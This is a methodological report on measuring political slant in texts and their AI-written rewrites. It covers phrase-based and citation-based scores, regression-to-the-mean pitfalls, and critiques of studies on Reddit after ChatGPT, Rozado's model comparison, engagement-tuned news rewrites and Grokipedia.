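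When a text contains only one or two of the phrases, a single word choice can push its score to an extreme. The standard deviation among Wikipedia articles with at least one phrase was 0.27 in 2010, nearly seven times that among newspapers. Some of this spread may reflect real differences in slant, but much of it probably comes from articles scored on only a few phrases. To limit the effect, Greenstein and Zhu capped the weights of the nine most extreme phrases on each side at the weight of the tenth. A single phrase can also distort a newspaper's score. The *Chicago Defender*, which Gentzkow and Shapiro dropped as an outlier, was more than 13 standard deviations from the average, and a large share of its hits were for "African American".

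The best remedy is to pool the phrase counts across many originals, do the same for their rewrites, and compute one score for each set, rather than scoring each text and averaging the scores. A text that loses its only scored phrase then counts as one deletion among thousands of uses, rather than as a shift all the way to the centre. To get a standard error, the researcher can repeatedly resample the originals with replacement, keeping each one together with its rewrites, and recompute the difference between the two scores each time.

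Texts should be pooled by their own political side rather than by outlet, because slant varies more within outlets than between them. Braghieri and colleagues found this even after subtracting rating noise, which would otherwise count as variation within outlets. They estimated the noise from the disagreement between two expert raters. Pooling all of one outlet's articles would therefore mix left-leaning texts with right-leaning ones, and if a model pulled both towards the middle, the two movements would largely cancel.

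Pooling needs a lot of text. Matching the phrase count of one average newspaper in the 2010 study would take over 3,000 Wikipedia articles, even counting only those that contain a scored phrase. A paired study can probably manage with fewer texts, because much of the noise is common to the original and its rewrite and cancels out, but a few dozen short posts will not be enough. Pooling also gives most weight to texts with many scored phrases, and it doesn't show which texts changed in slant.

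### Estimating direction and compression together

When the texts are long enough to score one by one, a regression can estimate both the direction of the movement and the compression:

s(R) = α + β · s(O) + error.

This is the earlier pulling formula with new letters. The slope β estimates m, the fraction of a text's distance from ν that survives the rewrite, and α estimates (1 − m) · ν, so ν = α / (1 − β). Suppose scores are centred near zero and the fitted line has α = −0.03 and β = 0.7. The model then pulls texts towards −0.10. An original at +0.4 moves 0.15 to the left, to +0.25, and one at −0.4 moves 0.09 to the right, to −0.31. A slope of 1 means all texts shift by the same amount, and a slope above 1 means their scores spread further apart.

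Noise in the originals' scores can produce a slope below 1 by itself, even if a model paraphrases every text without changing its politics. The originals that score furthest to the right do so partly because of their politics and partly because they happen to contain phrases like "harm that comes to". The paraphrases keep the politics but lose many of the accidental phrases, so their scores move back towards the average, an effect called regression to the mean. The same happens with paraphrases of the originals that score furthest to the left.

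How bad it gets depends on how much the model rewrites. Let λ be the share of the variation in the originals' scores that reflects real differences in slant, and ρ the fraction of the accidental part that survives the rewrite. If the accidental part is unrelated to the real slant, the fitted slope is on average

λβ + (1 − λ)ρ.

For members of Congress, λ was 0.37, and for single texts it is probably lower. The table shows the effect of a λ of 0.37.

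| True slope | Accidental phrases that survive | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no compression) | All | 1 |
| 1 (no compression) | Half | 0.69 |
| 1 (no compression) | None | 0.37 |
| 0.5 (strong compression) | All | 0.82 |

A thorough paraphrase can thus look like severe compression when there is none. A light edit that keeps nearly all the original phrases hides real compression. This alone would make it misleading to compare a "polish" prompt with a "rewrite completely" prompt by their fitted slopes.

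A second, independent measure of the originals, such as each author's party, corrects the bias from accidental phrases. Suppose the average Republican original scores 0.40 to the right of the average Democratic one, and the gap is 0.28 after rewriting. The slope is then 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7. Accidental phrases average out within each party, so they don't bias this slope, however many survive rewriting. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the same principle in their home-market correction for newspapers. Human ratings of the originals would also work, but a second phrase list built from the same speeches would not, because it would tend to contain the same mistakes as the first.

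This is also why the researcher should not use the phrase score itself to sort originals into left and right. Many of the texts sorted as "right" will have scored that way by chance, and their rewrites will score closer to the middle whatever the model does.

### Placebo edits and human editors

A placebo edit is one that should add no slant, such as correcting spelling or converting British spellings to American ones. The researcher applies it to the same originals and scores the results the same way. The average added slant should be close to zero and the slope close to 1. If they are not, the measure is producing false alarms. For example, correcting "estate taks" to "estate tax" might change the score because the counting program misses the misspelled phrase.

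Spelling corrections are an easy test, though, because they leave almost every phrase in place. To test a measure on thorough paraphrases, researchers need a placebo that changes as many words as the model does. They can replace words with synonyms chosen without regard to politics, then have readers from both parties confirm that nothing political has changed. For summaries, a program can delete sentences at random until the text is as short as the model's version. Any single random cut may remove more from one side than the other, but because the cuts involve no political choice, their average over many cuts shows the effect of shortening alone. If random cuts give a slope of 0.8, a slope of 0.8 for a model's summaries is no evidence that the model compresses political differences.

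The researcher can also check direction by shuffling the labels. For each original, the researcher tosses a coin and, if it comes up heads, reverses the sign of its average added slant. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large an overall average would arise by chance if the edits were equally likely to go either way. This check cannot detect false compression, because the two sides' drifts back to the middle already cancel out in the overall average.

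Placebos show whether the measure is at fault. They can't show whether a model adds more slant than a person would, because human editors change the politics of texts too. For that, the researcher gives people the same originals and the same instructions. The comparison is simple:

[s(model) − s(O)] − [s(human) − s(O)] = s(model) − s(human).

The original's score cancels out when the model's rewrite is compared with a human editor's, and so does its noise, except for accidental phrases that one editor keeps and the other removes. The human editors have political views too, so the study needs editors from both parties, randomly assigned to texts. Otherwise a model might seem to push texts to the right only because the human editors pushed them to the left.

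### What human revision did to Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, which makes it the closest thing to a large paired study of human editing. Its editors aim for a "neutral point of view", and its political articles became more neutral on average. In the 2012 working paper, where negative numbers indicate a Democratic slant, the average went from −0.53 in 2002 to −0.07 in 2010.

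Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, found that Wikipedia's average slant changed mainly because new articles leaned the other way. Most existing articles kept roughly the slant they arrived with, even after editors revised them. Similarly, web pages from after the arrival of chatbots may have different authors and topics from earlier pages, so a difference in slant between the two groups may not be due to chatbots. Comparing each text with its own revision avoids this problem.

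The paired figures in the working paper show much less movement. Greenstein and Zhu took up to ten versions of each article and compared the first with the last. Of the 68,253 articles with more than one version, 68% had no change in slant. This overstates their stability because it includes articles with no scored phrase in either version. Only 12,902 articles had a scored phrase in both, so at least 33,000 of the 46,187 "unchanged" articles had no measurable slant to begin with. Among the 12,902, about 9% had a slant that changed from one political side to the other. Articles from 2002 drifted towards neutral, from −0.53 in their first year to −0.29 in their ninth, while those created from 2004 onwards started close to neutral and mostly stayed there.

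Having more editors seems to make an article more neutral. An article with one standard deviation more contributors was 18% closer to neutral, other things equal, and *Open Content, Linus' Law, and Neutral Point of View* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2016) again found this pattern. More revisions by the same number of people were associated with 12% more distance from neutral, perhaps because of edit wars. In the comparison with Britannica, which used separate regressions for revisions and contributors, doubling either was associated with a Wikipedia article only about 0.01 closer to neutral. These figures are all observational, and controversial articles attract both more editors and more disputes.

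In *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators*, Greenstein, Gu and Zhu (2016) scored each article before and after every edit, treating consecutive edits by one person as one, and took the difference. This difference is the edit's added slant, though they use another name for it. They then averaged the differences for each of 2.9 million contributors. The average was exactly zero for 92.6% of them, probably mostly because their edits changed no scored phrases.

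The study's main finding, "opposites attract", is that the further right an article leaned, the further left the next contributor's average edit tended to be, and vice versa. Greenstein and colleagues conclude that people seek out articles they disagree with. But over 75% of the contributors made only one edit, so their average edit is the slant added by that edit. For them, the regression relates s(R) − s(O) to s(O), and noise in s(O) pushes the slope below zero even if nobody cares which way an article leans. The effect was stronger among one-time contributors than among the most active tenth, as it would be if this noise caused part of it.

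The scores contained some signal. Among people who edited without logging in, those in counties that had voted more Republican in 2000 made edits that leaned further right. The researchers also found the same pattern when they kept only each person's first edit to an article. This rules out editing wars as the explanation, but not regression to the mean, because the noise is in the article's score before the edit.

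Contributors' edits also became less slanted over the years. A later study, *Ideology and Composition Among an Online Crowd*, attributes 80% to 90% of the moderation in content to biased contributors contributing less, rather than to contributors learning to write more neutrally.

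## What has been found when phrase scores were applied to model-written text?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that uses party phrases to score both original texts and model rewrites of them. Researchers have applied phrase scores to text from a website where some people had begun writing with a model, and to text that models wrote from scratch. A large study of rewritten news articles measured slant in another way.

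### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 changed how people argue about politics on Reddit. It uses 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors from r/politics, the site's largest political forum.

The researchers took their phrase weights from the 2021 Congressional Record. Democrats that year favoured phrases such as "gun violence" and "American rescue plan", while Republicans favoured "gas prices" and "voter ID laws". "Federal income tax" was among both parties' top phrases. Scores run from −1 for the most liberal language to +1 for the most conservative. The researchers averaged each author's scores from 1 June to 1 December 2021 and classed averages below zero as liberal-leaning and those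 above zero as conservative-leaning. About 59% of authors were neutral.

A simple before-and-after comparison could mistake a seasonal change for an effect of ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change over the same months a year earlier:

estimate = (after − before, in 2022–23) − (after − before, in 2021–22).

"Before" means September to November and "after" means December to February. The estimate was −0.0030 for liberal-leaning authors and +0.0026 for conservative-leaning ones, so each side appeared to move away from the centre. Wang and colleagues call this substantial because it would push a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, though it is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of comment scores (0.035). Such a small shift can move a comment past many others, probably because so many scores are at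 or near zero.

The study examines comments on a platform and has no originals to compare them with, so even a solid result would not show what a model does to a text. It also has no record of who used ChatGPT. The researchers infer its use from style: longer comments, more passive verbs, wording that an older model can easily predict, and a low "human probability" from a detector that OpenAI published in 2019.

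The detector doesn't work well on these comments. It gave the average comment a 29% probability of being human, although three of the four three-month periods studied came before ChatGPT existed. One commenter openly posted ChatGPT's answer to a question about Republicans in Congress, and the detector gave that comment 13%, compared with 16.5% for the median comment.

### The control year moved and the treated year did not

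Wang and colleagues report enough regression coefficients to calculate how each group's average changed from period to period. The table sets the first period to zero.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sept–Nov 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| Dec 2021–Feb 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| Sept–Nov 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| Dec 2022–Feb 2023, after ChatGPT | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

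When ChatGPT arrived, liberal-leaning authors barely moved (−0.0001) and conservative-leaning authors moved slightly to the left (−0.0003). Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the control year, when both groups drifted back towards zero by 0.0029. Subtracting that drift makes the groups appear to have polarised in a year when they hardly changed.

The likely cause of the drift is regression to the mean, which also affects the Wikipedia study of contributors. For example, an author with no political leaning might post 20 comments between June and November 2021. One mentions "gun violence" and scores −0.1, and the rest score zero. The author's average is −0.005, so the author counts as liberal-leaning in the study. That winter the subject doesn't come up, and the average goes back to zero.

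Wang and colleagues sorted authors into liberal and conservative groups using a window that includes all of September to November 2021. Some people were placed in a group because of phrases they used by chance, so those phrases inflate the scores for that period and hardly affect the other three. In the table, the first period differs from the rest in this way for both groups.

The problem is hard to spot because the sorting window closed on 1 December 2021, almost exactly a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A week-by-week comparison of the two years will therefore show a sudden change at the launch even if ChatGPT had no effect. Wang and colleagues found such a change and attributed it to the launch.

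Regression to the mean should be strongest for authors whose averages are extreme or are based on few comments. The next table gives the figures for liberal-leaning authors. "Less active" means below the 90th percentile of commenting activity.

| Liberal-leaning authors | Estimated effect | Drift in the control year | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | −0.0022 | +0.0021 | −0.0001 |
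| Less active | −0.0082 | +0.0084 | +0.0002 |
| Most extreme third | −0.0146 | +0.0150 | +0.0004 |
| Middle third | −0.0025 | +0.0025 | 0.0000 |
| Most centrist third | −0.0007 | +0.0004 | −0.0003 |

The control year's drift accounts for at least about half of the apparent effect in every row, and for nearly all of it in four of the five rows. Conservative-leaning authors show the same pattern with the signs reversed.

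Wang and colleagues instead think the estimate is larger for less active authors because these authors relied more on ChatGPT. They base this on the authors' comments becoming longer, and being rated less likely to be human-written by a detector, relative to the year before. But the style measures have the same flaw. The estimated effect on length among less active liberal-leaning authors is +3.1 words, but their comments shrank by 3.2 words in the control year and by 0.2 words after ChatGPT's release. The detector also rated their comments slightly more likely to be human-written after the release. Long comments have more chances to contain a scored phrase, so sorting by phrase score probably selects people who happened to be writing at length during the sorting window.

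### Do the falsification tests rule this out?

Wang and colleagues reran the analysis with false release dates, which should produce no effect. Their results depend on which period falls inside the sorting window.

| Release date used | Period inside the sorting window | Liberal-leaning | Conservative-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 (true date) | Control year, before | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |
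| One year earlier | Treated year, before | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| Six months earlier | Control year, after | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| 8 November 2022 (midterm elections) | Control year, before and after | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

Moving the date back a year makes 2021–22 the treated year instead of the control year, so the drift is added rather than subtracted, and the estimates change sign but stay about the same size. Moving it back six months starts the control year's "after" period in June 2021, just as the sorting window opens. Authors look more partisan that summer than in the spring, so the following year looks like moderation by comparison. In the midterm test, both halves of the control year lie inside the window, so regression to the mean should produce little difference between them, and the estimates are small.

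The researchers are reassured by the reversed signs, which do show that no earlier trend towards polarisation could explain the main result. But a false date yielded an effect as large as the real one, which suggests that the design produces effects by itself.

A real seasonal pattern is unlikely to explain the drift, because the drift appears in only one of three winters, the one that began as the sorting window closed. The test with the date one year earlier also covers the winter of 2020–21, when liberal-leaning authors moved by −0.0003 and conservative-leaning authors by −0.0001.

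Wang and colleagues warn that their finding is "a relative deviation from the baseline trend rather than an absolute divergence". If the baseline trend is an artefact, little remains of the finding. There could still be a small real effect, and sorting authors by what they wrote before September 2021 would help to find it, because the sorting window would not overlap any of the four periods.

The study's other main result, that comments became less hostile, doesn't have this problem. The researchers didn't sort authors by hostility, so there was little reason to expect regression to the mean. The estimated change in hostility is −0.0039 for liberal-leaning authors and −0.0043 for conservative-leaning authors, and the change in the control year was only −0.0002. But hostility is a matter of tone rather than political slant, and the fall is only about 3% of a standard deviation.

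They also report that replies with a low human probability move further towards the slant of the post they answer than other replies do. A phrase score is poor evidence that models follow the politics of the text they are given, though it would matter a great deal for rewriting if they did. Someone who answers a post about gun violence will probably write "gun violence", even to disagree, and the replies labelled as model-assisted are also longer.

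### Agreement with classifiers

Wang and colleagues compared their phrase score with the output of seven programs that classify the politics of a text. The best match, a program trained on partisan speech, explained 0.099% of the variance in the phrase score, a correlation of about 0.03. The worst explained 0.0001%. All seven relationships were positive and statistically significant, but with 6.9 million observations almost any relationship would be significant.

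The main reason is probably that the comments are short. Among authors with a leaning, the median comment is only 21 words long. Across the whole sample, the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile scores are all exactly zero, so the phrase score can't distinguish between most comments.

The correlation is so low that the phrase score of one comment is almost useless for predicting how a classifier would label it. This doesn't show which measure is less accurate, since classifiers trained on news articles may also do badly on Reddit. Averaging over millions of comments reduces random noise, and the study's standard errors are only about 0.0001, but averaging doesn't remove any bias in how the researchers sorted the authors.

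### Comparing models with Congress

Phrase scores agree much better with other measures when researchers pool large amounts of text. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) tested his method on a million news articles from 48 outlets before using it to compare language models' writing with speeches in Congress. He grouped the articles by outlet and year, which works out to an average of about 3,000 or more per group. The resulting scores correlated at 0.80 with the outlets' bias ratings from the website AllSides.

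Rozado's phrase list follows Gentzkow and Shapiro's approach. He took remarks in Congress from 2010 to 2022, ranked two-word phrases by their chi-squared statistic, and kept the 1,000 most partisan phrases on each side. To remove congressional jargon, he dropped phrases that were rare in a sample of New York Times articles. He also dropped the 100 most common phrases, such as "New York".

He then had 28 models write about politics. For each of 27 policy topics, every model answered 30 prompts, such as one asking it to discuss how the United States could refine its policies on the topic. Every model also wrote 15 short texts about each of 290 public figures. In total, each model wrote 5,160 texts.

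To score a model, Rozado measured how far its use of the 2,000 phrases was from each party's. He used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are the shares of each phrase in two bodies of text, and m is the average of p and q, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m).

The divergence is 0 if the model and a party use the phrases in the same proportions and 1 if they share no phrases. The score is the model's divergence from Democrats minus its divergence from Republicans, so a negative score means the model writes more like a Democrat.

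Suppose the list had only "death tax" and "estate tax", and a model used "death tax" 30% of the time. With the 2005 counts from Congress, the model's divergence would be 0.02 from Democrats and 0.28 from Republicans, giving a score of −0.26.

All 20 chatbot-style models in Rozado's study used phrasing closer to that of Democrats. Six base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chatbots, leaned the same way but much less. The study also included two models trained further on politically skewed text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, as expected, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones.

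The RightwingGPT result suggests that the scale may tilt to the left. Rozado's possible explanation, which he calls speculative, is that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year" and "marine corps". If so, ordinary writing would also score as Democratic, and some of the lean he found in the chatbots would be unrelated to their politics.

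The choice of topics could add to the tilt. Voting rights was one of the policy topics, and "voting rights" is also one of the Democratic phrases, so any model that answered the question would be likely to use it. Other topics may have had the opposite effect, but without human answers to the same prompts it is hard to know how far the chatbots differ from people.

The models wrote all this text from scratch. A model that proposes policies in Democratic language might still keep most of a conservative's wording when asked to fix the grammar. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest. Rozado's results show that phrase scores can detect differences between models when there are thousands of texts from each, but those results can't be converted into an estimate of added slant.

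### Rewritten news articles

In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) compared original articles with their rewrites to find out whether a newspaper that uses a model to make its articles more engaging also makes them more politically divisive. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of 13,508 New York Times articles from 2019 to 2021 twice, once to be more engaging and once to be less engaging.

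The paper uses "slant" and "polarization" interchangeably, but it measures them with a model's ratings rather than a phrase score. GPT-4o-mini rated how politically divisive each version of an article was on a scale from 1 to 10. On about 1,000 of the articles, its ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with those of human readers.

The average rating was 5.53 for the originals, 5.89 for the more engaging versions and 3.09 for the less engaging ones. Ratings of the less engaging versions also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.95 compared with 2.37 for the originals. Asking for less engaging prose seems to have removed most of the differences in how divisive the articles were.

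Cheng and colleagues then trained two versions of Llama 3, a small open model from Meta, on pairs of rewrites. The first learned to prefer the more engaging rewrite in each pair. The second learned to prefer rewrites that were both more engaging and less divisive, with equal weight on each goal. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the two models' output on 983 articles that neither had trained on.

| Change from the original, on a 10-point scale | Trained for engagement only | Trained for both goals |
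|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +2.57 | +2.13 |
| Divisiveness | +1.75 | +0.80 |

The second model produced slightly less engaging text and added less than half as much divisiveness as the first. A newspaper can therefore limit the side effect, although this training did not remove it.

Rewriting pulled ratings strongly towards one point, which the averages don't show. The researchers trained nine versions of the second model with different weights on the two goals, and regressed the rating of each rewrite on the rating of its original. For each extra point of divisiveness in the original, the rewrite was only 0.26 points more divisive on average. At equal weights, the fitted line implies that articles rated below about 6.5 became more divisive and those rated above it became less so. Some of this pull may be regression to the mean in the judge's ratings.

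A divisiveness rating doesn't measure whether an article leans left or right. Cheng and colleagues treat a higher rating as a move to the left because articles in the Times mostly range from neutral to left-leaning. This is reasonable for most of the articles, but an edit that made an article more aggressively conservative would also raise its rating.

A smaller test on 534 news events did use a directional rating, with paragraphs from centrist outlets as the originals. A model trained to prefer left-leaning coverage moved the text 1.29 points to the left, and one trained to balance left and right moved it 0.16 points. The model judge could therefore detect a shift that the researchers had deliberately trained in, but this doesn't show how well it detects accidental shifts.

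A phrase score might give different results on the same articles. In an article about the shortage of coronavirus tests for senators returning to the Capitol, the engagement-only model added "startling revelation" and "chilling message", and the rating rose from 6 to 7. Such words change the tone, but few are likely to be on a list of party phrases. Scoring all 13,508 articles and their rewrites with phrase weights would take little compute and would show whether the more engaging versions also use more Democratic language.

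### The closest paired evidence

Later studies that compare original texts with model-written versions mostly use measures other than phrase scores. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) had a language model rate news articles and their summaries. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested rewrites of ten MSNBC items on human readers.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) is the closest to a paired study that uses phrase scores. It compares biographies of American politicians on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. Its main measure is a classifier that estimates whether the author of each sentence supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography was further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, but for only 53% of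 590 Democrats.

As a check, they counted phrases typical of Republicans in Congress, based on the 2019 work by Gentzkow and colleagues. These phrases appeared more often in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's (P < 10⁻¹⁴). Biographies of Democrats showed no clear difference (P = 0.52). The phrase counts match the classifier's results on which biographies changed, which is encouraging for both methods.

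Koch and Posztos also compared the two encyclopedias using the politicians' voting records in Congress, which don't depend on either text. On the classifier's scale, the difference between liberal and conservative politicians' biographies was about twice as large on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, which is the opposite of compression. Koch and Posztos suggest this might happen because the model writes about each politician in the voice of their supporters.

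These pairs are not strictly originals and rewrites. Earlier research called Grokipedia a "synthetic derivative" of Wikipedia, according to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), but its articles are much longer. A longer biography of a Republican may discuss balanced budgets and illegal immigration more, and so contain more Republican phrases without favoring the politician. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier can't separate describing a position from supporting it, and a phrase count can't either. They also don't report the size of the change in Republican phrases or any figures for Democratic ones, so the added slant can't be calculated from their check.

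## Can the sources that a rewrite cites reveal its slant?

A model can keep every partisan phrase in an article and still change its slant, for instance by cutting the only expert who disagreed with the others. A citation score estimates slant from the organisations or outlets that a text cites, so it may detect this kind of change, which phrase counts will usually miss.

### From citations to a voting score

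In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo (2005) developed the best-known citation score to place American news outlets on the same scale as politicians. Andrew Gelman questioned their use of the word "bias". Groseclose and Milyo say that their definition has nothing to do with honesty or accuracy, and that readers who dislike the word can substitute "slant".

They started with a list of 200 prominent think tanks and policy groups, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. They searched the Congressional Record from 1993 to 2002 for speeches that cited any of these groups. They measured each speaker's ideology with ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal lobby group that scores members of Congress by their votes. After ratings were adjusted to make years and chambers comparable, the average Republican scored 16.1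 and the average Democrat 84.3. They then counted citations of the same groups in news stories from 20 outlets, aiming for at least 300 citations from each.

The researchers wanted to count only citations in which the speaker or reporter treated a group as a disinterested expert, so they left out those that gave the group a political label, as in "even the conservative Heritage Foundation", or only criticised it. These decisions take judgement, so they hired about equal numbers of Gore and Bush supporters to make them.

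The model treats each citation as a choice among the groups. For a member of Congress with ADA score x_i, the appeal of citing group j is a_j + b_j·x_i plus a random term. Here a_j is the group's general appeal, which might come from a reputation for good research, and b_j is how much the appeal grows as the member becomes more liberal. With a standard assumption about the random term, the probability that the member cites group j takes the form known as a logit:

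P(i cites j) = exp(a_j + b_j·x_i) / Σ_k exp(a_k + b_k·x_i).

For a news outlet, the formula is the same except that an unknown score, c, replaces x_i. A computer searches for the values of a, b and c that make all the observed citations most probable. If there were only two think tanks and the New York Times cited the first twice as often as the second, the newspaper's score would match that of a member of Congress who did the same.

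Heritage is the reference group, with a and b set to zero. The centrist Brookings Institution has a b of 0.038. The average Democrat is 68.2 points above the average Republican, so the ratio of Brookings to Heritage citations should be about 13 times as high for the average Democrat as for the average Republican (exp(0.038 × 68.2)). The model uses only the groups' positions relative to one another, so nobody has to decide whether Brookings is liberal.

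By this measure, 18 of the 20 outlets were to the left of the average American voter, whom the researchers placed at 50.1. The news pages of the Wall Street Journal had the most liberal score, 85.1. The New York Times scored 73.7, close to that of the moderate Democratic senator Joe Lieberman. The two outlets to the right of the average voter were Fox News' *Special Report*, at 39.7, and the Washington Times, at 35.4.

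### Do reporters and politicians cite for the same reasons?

The method assumes that a reporter and a politician with the same views would cite the same groups in the same proportions. *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?* (Nyhan, 2012) gives three reasons to doubt this.

His first concerns expertise. Reporters may look for recognised specialists where politicians look for allies, and more of the specialists may work at liberal or centrist groups. A reporter might ask the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities about a technical tax question without feeling the need to quote Heritage for balance. Even a modest preference for specialists could distort the scores substantially. Suppose that Brookings and Heritage were the only groups, and that reporters' ratio of Brookings to Heritage citations were twice that of politicians with the same views. Every outlet's score would then be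 too high by ln(2)/0.038, or about 18 points, which is more than the 12.5 points that separated the average outlet in the study from the more conservative average voter.

Groseclose and Milyo reply that a difference between reporters and politicians could push the scores either way. When they added controls for how scholarly each group was, such as whether its staff had titles like "fellow" or "economist", the average score moved by less than three points. Nyhan doubts that these controls measure expertise. The controls put the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative lobby group, in the same category as the RAND Corporation, and some conservative groups had deliberately copied the job titles of older research institutes.

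Marketing could have a similar effect, since Heritage works hard to reach legislators. In the data, members of Congress cited Heritage 369 times and Brookings 320 times, while the media cited Heritage 288 times and Brookings 1,392 times. The model counts this contrast as evidence of liberal reporting, but it might arise partly because Heritage is good at lobbying Congress.

In his 2011 book *Left Turn*, Groseclose answers that such problems matter in theory but not in practice, because the citation scores agree with Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase scores. Nyhan checked this for the six outlets that both studies covered and found a correlation of 0.36. Leaving out the Wall Street Journal, which Groseclose thinks the phrase study mismeasured, raised it to 0.94, but leaving out the Washington Times instead lowered it to −0.90. With only six outlets, the result depends too much on which newspapers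 are included for the comparison to support either side.

Nyhan's third point is that the data on Congress cover ten years, but those on the Wall Street Journal cover four months of 2002. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many stories balanced quotations from Bush administration officials with one from a group such as Amnesty International. Officials are not on the list of think tanks, so only the Amnesty quotation would count, and a balanced story would look liberal.

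Groseclose and Milyo also offer a practical argument that their scale is centered correctly. Three of the four moderators of the 2004 presidential and vice-presidential debates came from the outlets that they had scored as most centrist, and they argue that John Kerry's campaign would not have accepted these moderators if the outlets were really conservative. But campaigns may accept a moderator for many reasons, and the argument can't rule out an error of several points. The study's ranking of outlets from left to right is more convincing than its estimates of how far each one is from the average voter.

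### Applying the score to a rewrite

The dispute matters less for added slant, which compares two versions of a text rather than a newspaper with a politician. Let r be a text's ratio of Brookings to Heritage citations, and d the extra appeal that Brookings has for writers because of its experts. If these are the only two sources, then

ln r = a + d + b·c.

Ignoring d makes the estimated score too high by d/b. If d is the same for the original and the rewrite, the error cancels, as does a:

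c(R) − c(O) = [ln r(R) − ln r(O)] / b.

High ADA scores are liberal, so the sign must be reversed to match the convention that positive numbers mean right-leaning. The error does not cancel if the model cites experts more often than the original author did. A model that replaces a campaign group's press release with a university study may appear to change the article's politics when it has only changed the type of source.

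Under this formula, the score of a short text would also be unstable. If a rewrite doubles the ratio of Brookings to Heritage citations, for example from one of each to two of Brookings and one of Heritage, the text moves 18 points to the left, more than a quarter of the distance between the average Republican and the average Democrat. The Drudge Report, a news website in the study, had 311 citations and a standard error of 3.1 points. Since standard errors usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, a text with three citations would have a standard error of about 32 points. A study of rewriting would therefore have to pool many texts, as with phrases.

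With more than two groups, and with a and b already estimated, the score is the value of c at which

Σ_j (n_j / N)·b_j = Σ_j P_c(j)·b_j,

where n_j is the number of times the text cites group j, N is its total number of citations, and P_c(j) is the logit probability at score c. In words, the average b of the groups in the text must equal the average that the model predicts for a writer with that score. A new source therefore moves the score left only if its b is above the average of those already there. Adding a moderately liberal group to a very liberal article moves it to the right.

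This score depends only on the sources a text cites, so a paraphrase that keeps every source has an added slant of zero, even if it changes the wording. The table compares the two kinds of score for an invented article about the estate tax that cites both Brookings and Heritage.

| Edit | Phrase score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces "estate tax" with "death tax" | Moves right | No change |
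| Cuts the quotation from Heritage | Changes only if the quotation contains scored phrases | Moves left |
| Writes "the conservative Heritage Foundation" | No change | Moves left, because the citation no longer counts |
| Changes "keep the tax" to "abolish the tax" | No change | No change |

The third edit affects the score only if someone reads each citation, as the coders of the 2005 study did. A program that counts names or links would miss it, and would also treat every mention of a group alike, although either side can cite the same group for support. The American Civil Liberties Union scored as centrist in the 2005 data, mainly because conservatives often cited its opposition to a campaign finance bill. One Republican senator, Mitch McConnell, made more than an eighth of the citations to it in Congress.

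Many of the texts that people ask models to edit, such as emails and social media posts, cite no sources, so they have no score. The method suits texts with many references that the model is allowed to change.

### What happened to Wikipedia's sources in Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the largest real case of this kind. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which Musk considers left-wing propaganda. The company's model, Grok, writes the articles, partly from Wikipedia's text.

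In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) started with the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles and found Grokipedia versions of 17,790. They combined eight measures of textual similarity into one score, and the pairs formed two distinct clusters. About a third of the pairs were very similar, and the rest diverged.

| | Very similar pairs | Divergent pairs | All pairs |
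|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 6,089 (34%) | 11,701 (66%) | 17,790 |
| Average words, Wikipedia | 5,062 | 6,915 | 6,280 |
| Average words, Grokipedia | 5,125 | 8,983 | 7,662 |
| References per 1,000 words, Wikipedia | 34 | 35 | 35 |
| References per 1,000 words, Grokipedia | 21 | 21 | 20 |

Even the articles that Grok barely changed, which are about as long as the originals, have fewer references. If a rewrite drops sources from both sides in proportion, the average slant of the remaining sources stays the same, so a citation score does not measure how much evidence was lost.

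Mohammadi and Yasseri rated each news outlet by the politics of its social media audience. They averaged the ratings of the outlets that each article cited and subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. The difference measures added slant using a very simple citation score, based on audiences instead of Congress.

The very similar pairs showed little change, as expected if they mostly cite the same outlets. The divergent articles moved to the right on average, although many moved left. Even after the shift, the outlets these articles cited most often were mainly left-leaning.

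The rightward shift was strongest in articles about religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was among the topics where the text changed most, but not among those with the largest shifts in sources. An earlier version of the study, *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* by Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), listed languages and business alongside religion and history, so only the results for religion and history seem secure.

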